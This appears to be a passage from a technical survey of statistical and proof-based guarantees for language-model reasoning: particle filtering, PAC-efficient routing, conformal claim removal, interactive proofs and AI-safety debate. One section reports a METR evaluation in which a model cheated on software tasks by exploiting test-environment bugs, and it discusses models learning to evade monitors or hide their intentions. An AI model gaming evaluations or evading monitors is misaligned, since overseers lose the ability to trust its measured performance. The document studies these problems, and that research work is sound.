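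The goal is to draw from the model's own correct solutions, each with its natural relative frequency. For solutions of H steps, the total variation distance between this target and what the filter produces is at most

√(C/N) × (H + √D_1 + … + √D_(H−1)).

C is the largest factor by which a single step can raise the chance of success. D_h measures how far the scores after step h are from perfect, and is zero if they are perfect. Because every solution in the target is correct, the formula also bounds the chance of not getting a correct solution.

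In the 20-step example, C is 2. With perfect scores, the bound requires 80,000 particles to keep the error below 10 percent. Doubling the length of the chain quadruples that number, whereas the number of complete attempts would rise from a million to a trillion.

The bound can greatly overestimate how many particles are needed. Suppose a particle filter has to get through the 20 two-lane networks, and one step after each choice of lane reveals whether it was right. Even if the scores give no hint before that step, 32 particles succeed more than 99.99 percent of the time, because at least one particle nearly always picks the right lane and gets copied. The bound requires 72 million particles to guarantee a 99 percent chance of success.

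But 32 particles are far too few if 100 uninformative steps separate the choice from the outcome. The filter redraws its particles after every step, and this random copying eliminates the right lane nearly half the time in each network. A designer could avoid this by redrawing only when the scores differ.

When a check decides which steps to keep, false acceptances are the most harmful errors, but in a particle filter underestimates can be worse. If the final check is exact, overrating a path wastes particles, while underrating one may cause the filter to lose the only route to a solution. Golowich and colleagues prove a second bound in which rare, severe underestimates add only the probability of encountering them to the bound.

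They also prove limits on the method. Even with perfect scores, standard particle filtering needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H. With a single particle, for example, the scores have no effect because there is no other particle to compare it with. A modified version that rejects some new steps and tries again needs only one particle when the scores are perfect. If the scores are only within a constant factor of the truth, any method that looks just one step ahead needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as log H / log log H.

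In the first experiments, the target was the base model with a different prompt, which let the researchers separately vary how closely the base model's next steps matched the target's and how good the scores were. Sampling error rose as either the match or the scores got worse, much as the theory predicts.

The results on mathematics were less clear. On most problems in the Math500 set, 32 particles were right more often than the best of 32 complete solutions. But better scores on the theory's measures didn't go with higher accuracy, and worse scores often did. One possible reason is that these scores reflect how well a system samples from all the correct proofs, while a user needs only one. A system that always returns the same correct proof is perfectly accurate but samples poorly. The measure D is therefore not much use for predicting accuracy.

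### Going back one step at a time

A search that follows a single path can also recover from bad scores if it can undo steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), by Rohatgi and colleagues, introduces one such method, VGB, based on a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum developed in 1989.

Small scoring errors multiply over a chain of steps. Suppose a system never backtracks and chooses each step with probability proportional to its score. At every point there are two equally good options, but one gets a score 10 percent too high and the other 10 percent too low. After 19 steps, the path of only overrated steps is about six times (1.1^19) as likely as it should be.

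VGB sometimes deletes the latest step instead of adding one. In this type of walk, going back has a weight equal to the current score, and each possible next step has a weight equal to its probability under the model times its new score. If a partial solution has a score of 0.8 but its continuations average 0.2, the walk goes back 80 percent of the time. The walk is therefore more likely to add a step if it is overrated, but also likely to delete it if the continuations score lower.

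These weights keep the errors from multiplying. In the long run, the walk crosses each link equally often in both directions, at a rate that depends only on the probability and score of the longer of the two partial solutions. For a complete solution, that score is exact, so errors in earlier scores don't affect how often the walk arrives there. Particle filtering achieves something similar by dividing each new score by the old one, so that the intermediate scores cancel when we multiply the ratios along a path.

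Although the walk deletes only one step at a time, it can leave a bad step without trying every continuation, so it avoids the exponential delay of Tree of Thoughts. If the scores are completely uninformative, it is as likely to go back as forward, and it gets out of a 20-step dead end in about 400 moves on average. But the same back-and-forth movement slows it down on good paths. The time it needs grows with the square of the length, so a 1,000-step solution takes on the order of a million sequential moves. Particle filtering takes 1,000 rounds, although each round may involve many particles.

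## Setting thresholds for thinking longer or declining to answer

Many questions don't need the extra computation that voting, verification and search require. A system can save money by using a slow reasoning model only where a fast model is likely to fail. It can also decline to answer when neither model is reliable enough. Both decisions usually depend on a threshold. The system uses the fast model's answer only if that answer's uncertainty score is below the threshold. Calibration means choosing the threshold using questions with known outcomes.

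### Choosing a threshold from 500 questions

Suppose a designer draws 500 questions at random from those the system will receive. The fast model answers each one, and each answer gets an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The slow model answers the same questions, and the designer records a loss wherever the two answers differ. At each threshold, the designer counts only the losses on questions with scores below it, because the slow model would handle the others. The counts in this table are made up.

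| Threshold | Questions left to the fast model | Losses | Loss rate over all 500 | Exact 95% upper bound | Hoeffding 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 200 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.2 | 320 | 8 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.4 | 450 | 27 | 5.4% | 7.4% | 10.9% |

The 500 questions may have been unusually easy, so the designer needs an upper confidence bound on the loss rate, a number that is at least as high as the true rate in, say, 95 percent of samples. The exact binomial bound is about 4.6 percent, the true rate at which 15 or fewer losses in 500 would happen only 5 percent of the time. If the error tolerance is 5 percent, the designer can choose a threshold of 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 would use less compute, but its bound is above 5 percent.

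Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate. For 500 questions and 95 percent confidence, that is 5.5 percentage points, so it couldn't certify a 5 percent tolerance even with no observed losses. At an observed rate of 3 percent, certifying that tolerance would take about 3,745 questions. The bound is loose here because it covers any loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary as much as coin flips. Rare yes-or-no losses vary much less, and the exact bound uses this, but it doesn't apply to partial losses, such as a score for how similar two essays are.

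A third option is to approximate the count of losses with a normal distribution, which gives a bound of 4.3 percent for 15 losses. But this bound can be too low when losses are rare. In *PAC Reasoning*, Zeng and colleagues simulated calibration on 500 questions, with a 5 percent limit on the chance of allowing an unsafe threshold. The normal approximation allowed an unsafe threshold in 6.7 percent of runs, and in 11.7 percent when the losses and the tolerance were both a quarter as large. With the exact bound, the figures were 4.1 and 4.3 percent. Hoeffding's bound never allowed an unsafe threshold, because using it meant that every question went to the slow model.

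Fixed-sequence testing lets the designer test many thresholds without a union bound, even though each threshold's bound has a 5 percent chance of being too low. The designer lists the thresholds before seeing the data, tests them from the lowest up, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. If the lowest threshold fails, the slow model answers everything. Let u* be the first threshold on the list whose true loss is above the tolerance. The designer can end up with an unsafe threshold only if u* passes its test, which has at most a 5 percent chance of happening. Nobody knows which threshold is u*, but it doesn't depend on the sample, so one bound is enough.

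### PAC-efficient reasoning

Zeng and colleagues' method applies this procedure to reasoning models. Let R be the average loss of the combined system relative to the slow model, over questions from a stated distribution. The system is PAC-efficient if

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Their theorem states that fixed-sequence testing achieves this if the upper bound at each threshold is valid on its own. The calibration questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as later questions. The theorem assumes nothing about the quality of the models or the score, so the guarantee holds even if the score is useless. In that case, the system saves little or nothing.

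The experiments used two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, one trained to reason at length and one to answer more directly. One uncertainty score was 1 minus the average probability that the fast model gave to the tokens it wrote. The other came from asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct and averaging over ten tries. These stated confidences tended to cluster at a few values, so a small change in the threshold could move many questions across it, and the savings varied more from run to run than with the first score.

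On problems with known answers, the researchers counted a loss only when the slow model was right and the combined system was wrong. The tolerance then limits the accuracy lost by using the fast model, but calibration needs an answer key. The results below use the score based on token probabilities and cover mathematics problems (MATH-500) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Each experiment used 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets.

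| | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerance | 3% | 8% |
| Average loss on test questions | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Questions sent to the slow model | 21% | 23% |
| Tokens saved | 38% | 23% |
| Runs with test loss within the tolerance | 89 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| The same, calibrating on observed loss without a confidence bound | 36 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The confidence bound clearly matters, but 89 and 85 are both below the 95 that the stated confidence might suggest. Part of this shortfall is harmless, because the guarantee concerns the true loss rate, and the loss rate measured on a test set of 200 or 500 questions can exceed the true rate by chance.

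The bound was also too optimistic. To avoid running the slow model on every calibration question, the method draws questions repeatedly from the calibration set and uses the slow model's answer for a random half of the draws. The bound accounts for the randomness of these draws but not for the choice of calibration questions. With the settings in the experiments, the two sources of error are about equally large. By a rough calculation, the chance of approving a threshold just above the tolerance is therefore 12 percent instead of 5. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a valid bound must account for both sources. Running the slow model on all the calibration questions and using the exact binomial bound would solve the problem for yes-or-no losses.

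A strict tolerance requires more computation. On MATH-500, lowering it from 5 to 1 percent raised the share of questions sent to the slow model from 9 to 63 percent, while accuracy rose from 93.7 to 95.5 percent. The fast model also has to answer every question before the system can score its uncertainty, so a system that sends nearly everything to the slow model uses more computation than the slow model alone.

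The savings in the table don't include the cost of calibration. At the prices in the paper, 500 ZebraLogic puzzles cost $1.98 with the combined system and $4.64 with the slow model. Calibrating on another 500 puzzles would cost roughly $3.65, which the savings would cover after about 700 puzzles.

The same procedure can bound the average loss on a fixed batch, such as 10,000 questions that a company wants answered. The company runs the slow model on a random sample of the batch and calibrates on the results. The guarantee holds regardless of where the questions came from, because the only randomness in it is the choice of sample.

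### Why the slow model is the standard

As with any PAC-efficient system, the guarantee doesn't limit the slow model's own errors. Besides the argument that deployers already trust the slow model, *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* defends using it as the reference because correct answers are often unavailable or expensive in deployment, whereas the slow model's answer is available by running the model. A designer with an answer key can also bound the combined system's error rate by adding a bound on the slow model's errors. If the slow model gets 50 of 500 calibration questions wrong, the exact 95 percent bound on its error rate is 12.5 percent. With a 5 percent tolerance for the loss from the fast model, the combined system is wrong on at most 17.5 percent of questions. This holds with 90 percent confidence, because either bound could fail.

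Measuring loss relative to the slow model also ensures that a safe choice always exists, because sending every question to the slow model gives zero loss. If the designer instead required at most 5 percent error relative to the truth, and the slow model was wrong on 10 percent of questions, sending it every question wouldn't meet the target. The system would probably have to decline some questions.

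### Guarantees for groups of questions and for single questions

*Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* divides questions into groups and calibrates a separate threshold for each, because an average can hide a high loss in one subject. On MATH-500 with a tolerance of 5 percent, separate thresholds kept the loss within the tolerance in every group, whereas a single threshold did not.

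Separate thresholds can also save computation. Suppose the fast model's uncertainty is high in algebra, where it is nearly always right, and low in geometry, where it is often wrong. A single threshold low enough to limit the geometry errors would send many algebra questions to the slow model unnecessarily.

However, each group needs its own calibration questions. Dividing 500 questions evenly among ten subjects leaves 50 for each. Even if the fast model causes no losses on those 50, the exact bound is 5.8 percent, so every question goes to the slow model when the tolerance is 5 percent. Each group needs at least 59 questions before the fast model can answer any. The 95 percent confidence also applies to each group separately, so the chance that at least one of the ten exceeds its tolerance can be as high as 40 percent. Setting δ to 0.5 percent per group brings this chance below 5 percent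 but raises the minimum to 104 questions per group.

If nobody has labelled the groups, the method can form them by clustering the uncertainty scores. The designer can use one part of the calibration set to find the clusters and the rest to set the thresholds, or use all of it for both and add a safety margin. But these clusters may not match the groups users care about. For example, a guarantee for questions with middling scores as a group may not hold for someone who asks only about geometry.

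The smallest possible group is a single question. *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (2025) proves that a guarantee for every question would require the system to use the fast model with probability at most δ on almost every question where that model's loss is above the tolerance.

*Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* concludes that the system would have to use the slow model for almost every question. The theorem is narrower, since it allows any use of the fast model on questions where its answer is good enough, but those questions are hard to identify without running the slow model. Suppose the fast model is wrong on 2 percent of easy-looking questions. With δ at 5 percent, the system has to send each of these to the slow model at least 95 percent of the time. If nothing distinguishes them from the other 98 percent,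 it has to do the same with all the easy-looking questions.

### Calibrating while the system is in use

A new service may have no calibration set. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* presents B-PAC ("betting PAC"), which calibrates during use. The slow model answers every question at first, and B-PAC raises the threshold as evidence accumulates.

When the fast model answers a question alone, the system can't compare its answer with the slow model's. The system therefore sends a random share of the easy-looking questions, say 10 percent, to the slow model anyway. Each loss found this way counts nine times, because for each one found, on average nine others reached users unchecked.

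An operator who recomputes an ordinary 95 percent bound after every question gets many chances for the bound to be wrong. B-PAC avoids this with an imaginary bet on each threshold. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the threshold is safe. After each question, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(ε − Z),

where Z is the weighted loss just observed and λ is the stake, which the system sets before the question arrives. If the threshold's true loss is above ε, the gambler loses money on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The system adopts a threshold only while the wealth for it and for every lower threshold is at least 1/δ. The guarantee covers all times at once, so the operator can check the results as often as they like.

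With ε at 5 percent and δ at 10 percent, the gambler has to multiply the starting money by ten. If the system checks 10 percent of easy-looking questions and the gambler bets the largest stake the method allows, this takes about 410 questions without a loss. The stake has to be small because a single loss found in a random check could otherwise bankrupt the gambler. Checking half of the easy-looking questions during a warm-up period allows larger stakes and cuts the number of questions to about 80.

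On a mix of instruction-following and reasoning questions with a tolerance of 8 percent, B-PAC sent 19 percent of questions to the slow model and saved 41 percent of the tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, it sent 47 percent and saved 22 percent. The observed loss stayed below the tolerance in both cases. A similar method based on Hoeffding's inequality sent nearly every question to the slow model. B-PAC also has a stricter version for questions that change over time.

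### When a cheap check is enough

A system can also save money on checking. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak checks, such as a verifier's score, from strong ones, such as inspection by an expert. Its method sets two thresholds on the weak score. The system accepts a response above the upper threshold, rejects one below the lower threshold, and requests a strong check if the score falls in between.

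They prove that this is the best possible policy based on the weak score alone, provided the score is calibrated in another sense of the word, meaning that, for example, 80 percent of responses with a score of 0.8 are correct. But if a model is right 60 percent of the time, a verifier that gives every response a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't separate right responses from wrong ones. To save strong checks, the scores also have to be close to 0 or 1 most of the time.

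The method adjusts its thresholds during use and doesn't require a calibrated score. Suppose the target is to accept at most 5 percent of wrong responses without a strong check. When a strong check finds a wrong response that scored above the upper threshold, the system raises that threshold. When the wrong response scored below the threshold, the system lowers it by one nineteenth as much. The two movements balance when 1 in 20 wrong responses scores above the threshold. The lower threshold moves in a similar way to limit false rejections. The system also runs strong checks on a random share of the responses it would otherwise accept or reject outright, because without them it could keep accepting wrong responses undetected. It gives the results of these checks more weight.

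The theorem limits both kinds of error for any sequence of responses, even if each rejection affects what the solver writes next. But the limit is the target plus a margin that shrinks slowly. With random checks on 10 percent of responses, a step size of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the margin on false acceptances is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses and 3 points after 100,000. In the experiments, both error rates settled near their targets of 15 percent, much better than the theorem guarantees.

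Kiyani and colleagues also measured how many strong checks the method saves. This table shows the results for a model that solves small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, with the same target for both kinds of error.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Target 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Target 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Target 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
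| Target 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a target of 1 percent, the method used 46 percent fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The savings were smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. On those problems, the method reached 60 percent accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem. Running a strong check on every response gave 63.5 percent accuracy with 2.8 checks per problem.

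As with any verifier, the share of accepted responses that are wrong also depends on how often the solver is wrong. If 70 percent of the solver's responses are wrong, and the verifier accepts 15 percent of wrong responses and rejects 15 percent of correct ones, then 29 percent of the accepted responses are wrong.

### Removing doubtful claims

A system can remove the least certain parts of its answer instead of declining the whole question. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold by ranking past cases. The system splits a language model's answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes every claim that scores below the threshold.

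To choose the threshold, people label the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the designer finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. With 99 calibration answers and a tolerance of 10 percent, the designer sorts the thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. If a new answer comes from the same source, the threshold it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the 90th threshold has a 90 percent chance of removing all its false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto report that the method can guarantee 80 to 90 percent correctness while keeping most of the original text.

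This guarantee has no separate δ, because the 90 percent is an average over calibration sets as well as new questions. An individual calibration set can therefore do worse. With 99 calibration answers, about one set in 20 leads to a threshold with a true error rate above 15 percent. PAC-efficient reasoning controls this risk explicitly with upper confidence bounds.

Removing claims one at a time can also ruin an argument. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives an example from the proof that √2 is irrational. The step "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If the system deletes the equation and keeps the conclusion, every remaining claim may be true, but the reader has no reason to believe that p² is even.

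*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) describes a method that removes reasoning steps that are too risky at a given threshold, along with every step that depends on them. To track these dependencies, a language model draws a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that use it. In calibration, an answer counts as correct only if each remaining step is true and follows from the question, known facts or earlier remaining steps. On mathematics problems, with a target of 90 percent correct answers, the method kept at least 80 percent of the original claims.

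The graph is only an approximation, because the model that draws it can miss a dependency. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes the ideal version, in which every sound step can be traced back to the question or known facts and no unsound step can. With such a graph, the system could output all the sound steps without needing a threshold. The paper also assumes that adding sound steps to an argument leaves its existing steps deducible. This is reasonable for mathematics but less so for medicine, where a further fact about a patient can overturn a diagnosis.

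For a question with a single final answer, this method often amounts to declining to answer. If the answer depends on all 20 steps of a chain and the system removes step 12, it also has to remove the answer. The user is left with 11 steps that may all be correct but don't answer the question.

### The error rate among answered questions

A system that declines often can have a low error rate over all questions and still be wrong often when it answers. Suppose it declines 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of the other 100 wrong. Its error rate is 3 percent over all questions and 30 percent among the answers it gives. Conformal filtering has the same weakness because an empty output contains no false claims. If a system with an error tolerance of 10 percent returns nothing for 80 percent of questions, up to half of its other outputs may contain an error.

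The remedy is to calibrate on the error rate among answered questions. Suppose the system in this section's first example declines to answer at or above the threshold instead of using the slow model, and each loss is a wrong answer. The exact 95 percent bounds are then as follows.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Bound on errors over all questions | Bound on errors among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
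| 0.1 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 320 | 8 | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 15 | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.4 | 450 | 27 | 7.4% | 8.2% |

If at most 5 percent of the answers given may be wrong, the designer has to choose a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the system answers 64 percent of questions instead of 80 percent. Fixed-sequence testing still works, although the error rate among answers doesn't necessarily rise with the threshold. But the list of thresholds shouldn't start too low, because at a threshold where the system answers only 20 of the 500 questions, the test fails even if all 20 answers are right, and the search stops there.

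*PAC Reasoning* cites an earlier method, Trust or Escalate, that gives this kind of guarantee for language models acting as judges. The method may decline to give a judgment, and it limits how often the judgments it accepts disagree with people's.

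## Guarantees against a solver that exploits the check

Testers usually measure a check's error rate on outputs that the solver produced without optimizing to pass the check. The resulting error bound can fail when the solver searches for answers that pass or is rewarded in training for passing.

The chance of accepting at least one wrong answer grows with the number of attempts. If each wrong answer has an independent 1 percent chance of passing the verifier, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. To keep this risk below 1 percent, the false acceptance rate would have to be about 0.01 percent.

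Training can do more damage, because it changes which wrong answers the solver writes. Suppose that on hard problems, 1 attempt in 1,000 is right and 10 in 1,000 are wrong but pass the verifier. If training makes accepted answers more common and keeps their proportions the same, the solver eventually writes almost only accepted answers, and 10 out of 11 of them are wrong. The verifier hasn't changed, but its false acceptance rate has risen from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

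The tester can remeasure the rate on the trained solver's outputs, but each further round of training against the verifier makes the latest measurement outdated.

### How cheating changed a measurement

METR (2026) had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated 50% horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

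| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three estimates also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a success in each of them.

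METR found it reassuring that the bad behavior was obvious enough for people to notice. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR approves of OpenAI not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. A monitor is also a check, and its error rate can rise under training, like the verifier's in the example above.

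### A guarantee that covers every strategy

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The prover can be a language model. The verifier here is a fixed procedure rather than a trained model, and its questions depend partly on its own random choices.

For example, someone who can't tell red from green might want to check a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colors. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same color, the friend can only guess, so the probability of 20 correct answers in 20 rounds is below one in a million.

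An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that for every true claim, an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means that for every false claim, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, called the soundness error, no matter what the prover does.

Here s is the maximum chance, over the verifier's random choices, that any given false claim passes, not the share of typical false claims that pass. If s is 1 percent, the chance that at least one of 100 false claims passes can still be as high as 63 percent. The verifier can lower this risk by running each check three times with new random choices and accepting only if all three succeed. The limit is then one in a million for each claim, and one in 10,000 that any of the 100 passes. Repeating the check does not help if a trained verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

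Training the prover against the verifier can't raise the acceptance rate for false claims above s, because s is the limit for every prover strategy. This guarantee requires the verifier to keep its random choices secret until the prover has committed to an answer. In Freivalds' algorithm, a prover that knew the random vector in advance could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

### Models that prove their answers

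In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to trained models. A Self-Proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a hand-written verifier. The verifier is not trained, and its soundness follows from a mathematical analysis of its code.

The model's verifiability is the share of random questions on which the verifier accepts its answer. This is an average, so the share may be low for some kinds of question. But the soundness limit applies to every individual answer, including answers to questions unlike those in training.

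If s is zero, every accepted answer is right. Otherwise, the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the solver, as it does for learned verifiers.

The experiment used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of integers that give the answer when each is multiplied by one of the inputs and the results are added. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and one proof is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier must also check that 6 divides both inputs. No proof exists for a wrong answer, so s is zero.

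| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, the verifier would reject nearly two fifths of the answers even though they are right. Intermediate steps from the standard method for finding the proof removed most of these false rejections. The gain from reinforcement learning is less clear, because the paper gives three different figures for the starting point, 40, 48 and 60.3 percent.

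The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for passing the check. The same incentive made the verifier in the opening example unreliable, but it is safe here because the model can pass only with a right answer. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their method. The guarantee applies to this training only if the reward comes from a sound verifier, and a set of software tests usually isn't one.

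The method needs a separate verifier for each kind of task, and the experiments also used a separate model for each. A greatest common divisor is easy to compute directly, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to write such proofs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers, which could extend the approach to tasks where nobody can write a verifier by hand, but a learned verifier's soundness needs its own evidence. A human verifier may also make mistakes, a case that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* examines.

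### Checking a classifier that someone else trained

A similar guarantee can apply to a whole classifier, such as a model that labels reasoning steps as right or wrong. Suppose a company collects data, trains a classifier, and claims that hardly any other classifier of the same type would do better. A customer can estimate this classifier's error rate from a modest random sample, but ruling out a much better alternative is hard.

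Goldwasser and colleagues proposed PAC verification for this situation in 2021. The customer is the verifier and the company is the prover. The customer draws a small random sample and questions the company. Whatever the company does, with probability at least 1 − δ the customer either rejects or gets a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in a stated class. If the company is honest, the customer gets such a classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.

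Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, work out how much less data verification can take than learning. Learning a class with VC dimension d takes on the order of d examples. Verification always takes at least on the order of √d examples, and for some classes that many are enough.

One such class consists of rules that mark up to d ranges of a number, such as the frequencies at which a machine vibrates too much. The prover divides the number line into bins that hold equal shares of the data and reports how the labels are distributed in each. The verifier tests this report against its own sample, then uses the report to choose a rule. Pairs of data points that land in the same bin can reveal a false report, so the verifier doesn't need enough data to fill every bin. Such pairs start to appear when the sample size reaches about the square root of the number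 of bins, just as shared birthdays appear in fairly small groups.

With 10,000 ranges, √d is 100 times smaller than d, but the verifier's sample also grows faster than the learner's as ε shrinks. At an ε of 5 percent, the formulas imply that the verifier needs about 22 times less data than the learner, ignoring constants and the effect of δ. The honest prover needs a sample proportional to d², much more than ordinary learning requires, so PAC verification reduces the data the verifier needs but not the total.

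The guarantee also holds only on average over a distribution, so it doesn't protect the customer from a solver that later searches for the classifier's mistakes.

### Debate about one disputed step

Many tasks have no exact verifier because correctness depends on human judgment. For example, an expert may have to decide whether each passage of a long contract is right, and reading all of it may cost too much. Complexity theorists represent such judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect.

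Some computations that use an oracle have no efficient interactive proof with one prover. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the result depends on every answer from an unpredictable oracle, the verifier has to check them all.

Debate adds a second prover to find the mistake. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one model writes out every step of its work, an opposing model names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If there is a mistake, an honest opponent can win by redoing the work and finding the first wrong step. The opponent loses if every step is right, whichever one it names. By comparison, checking one random step of a million-step argument has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single mistake.

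"Doubly efficient" means the honest debater and the judge both do a limited amount of work. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time on the order of T log T. The judge's time grows only with log T, and the judge asks for a fixed number of human judgments. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This version requires cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a debater that don't see one another's answers.

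PAC-reasoning tests every part of a procedure on many sampled problems, while debate checks one part of the work on the actual problem and relies on the opponent to choose the right part.

People often disagree, so a second theorem allows each human judgment to be random. Suppose a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn excludes one study as flawed. It must estimate how likely a human rater is to agree, for example 75 percent. If the opponent objects, the judge asks many raters and compares the share who agree with 75 percent.

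This theorem requires that if every judgment's probability shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. K is about 1 if the final answer copies one judgment chosen at random. It is close to T if T judgments must all come out the same way, as in a chain of reasoning where any error invalidates the conclusion. The number of human judgments grows with K², so debate saves judgments only if K is well below √T.

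Even when K is 1, the protocol with its published constants requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, and the honest side is then guaranteed only a 60 percent chance of winning. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that chance. The constants can probably be made much smaller, but the theorem as stated doesn't describe a practical procedure.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

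Writing out every step may take too much work. In a recursive debate, the first model splits its claim into a few smaller claims. The opponent picks one to challenge, the first model splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what is left. The debate examines only one path through the argument, so nobody has to write out all of it.

But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims that are too hard to check. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The test shows that at least one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows how to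 do that quickly. If one claim in ten is false at each of six levels, an opponent that chooses claims at random finds the flaw in one debate in a million.

Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments on debate. In this problem, a debater correctly believes that an argument contains a mistake but can't say where it is, as the debate requires, so the belief is useless.

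*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the opponent's task. The prover still splits the claim, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only gives probabilities for the smaller claims. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover gets the direction right.

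Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true while stating that exactly one is false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

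The theorem guarantees that an honest prover that knows the answers to its smaller claims can earn at least a certain reward if its argument is also stable, as defined below. It also guarantees that, against any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. As a result, if training reaches the right equilibrium, in which the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover's strategy, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5x of questions correctly. Here x is a small number that also sets how often the conditions may fail.

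Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most probability p of being wrong, the larger claim has at most probability ρp of changing. Suppose a conclusion follows from the majority of five studies, all of them sound. The conclusion changes only if at least three studies fail, so ρ is 5/3. If the conclusion instead needs all five claims to be true, ρ is 5, the largest possible value for five claims.

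The difference grows quickly with the number of rounds, because the theorem raises ρ to the power of that number plus one. The table shows what the theorem requires for five rounds and at least 95 percent correct answers when x is 1 percent.

| How the five claims support the conclusion | ρ | Minimum reward for an honest prover | How often each condition may fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A majority is enough | 5/3 | 1/21 | 1 problem in 2,100 |
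| All must be true | 5 | 1/15,625 | 1 problem in 1.6 million |

Chains of reasoning in which every step matters are therefore the worst case for this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them, which loses some right answers but doesn't reward wrong ones.

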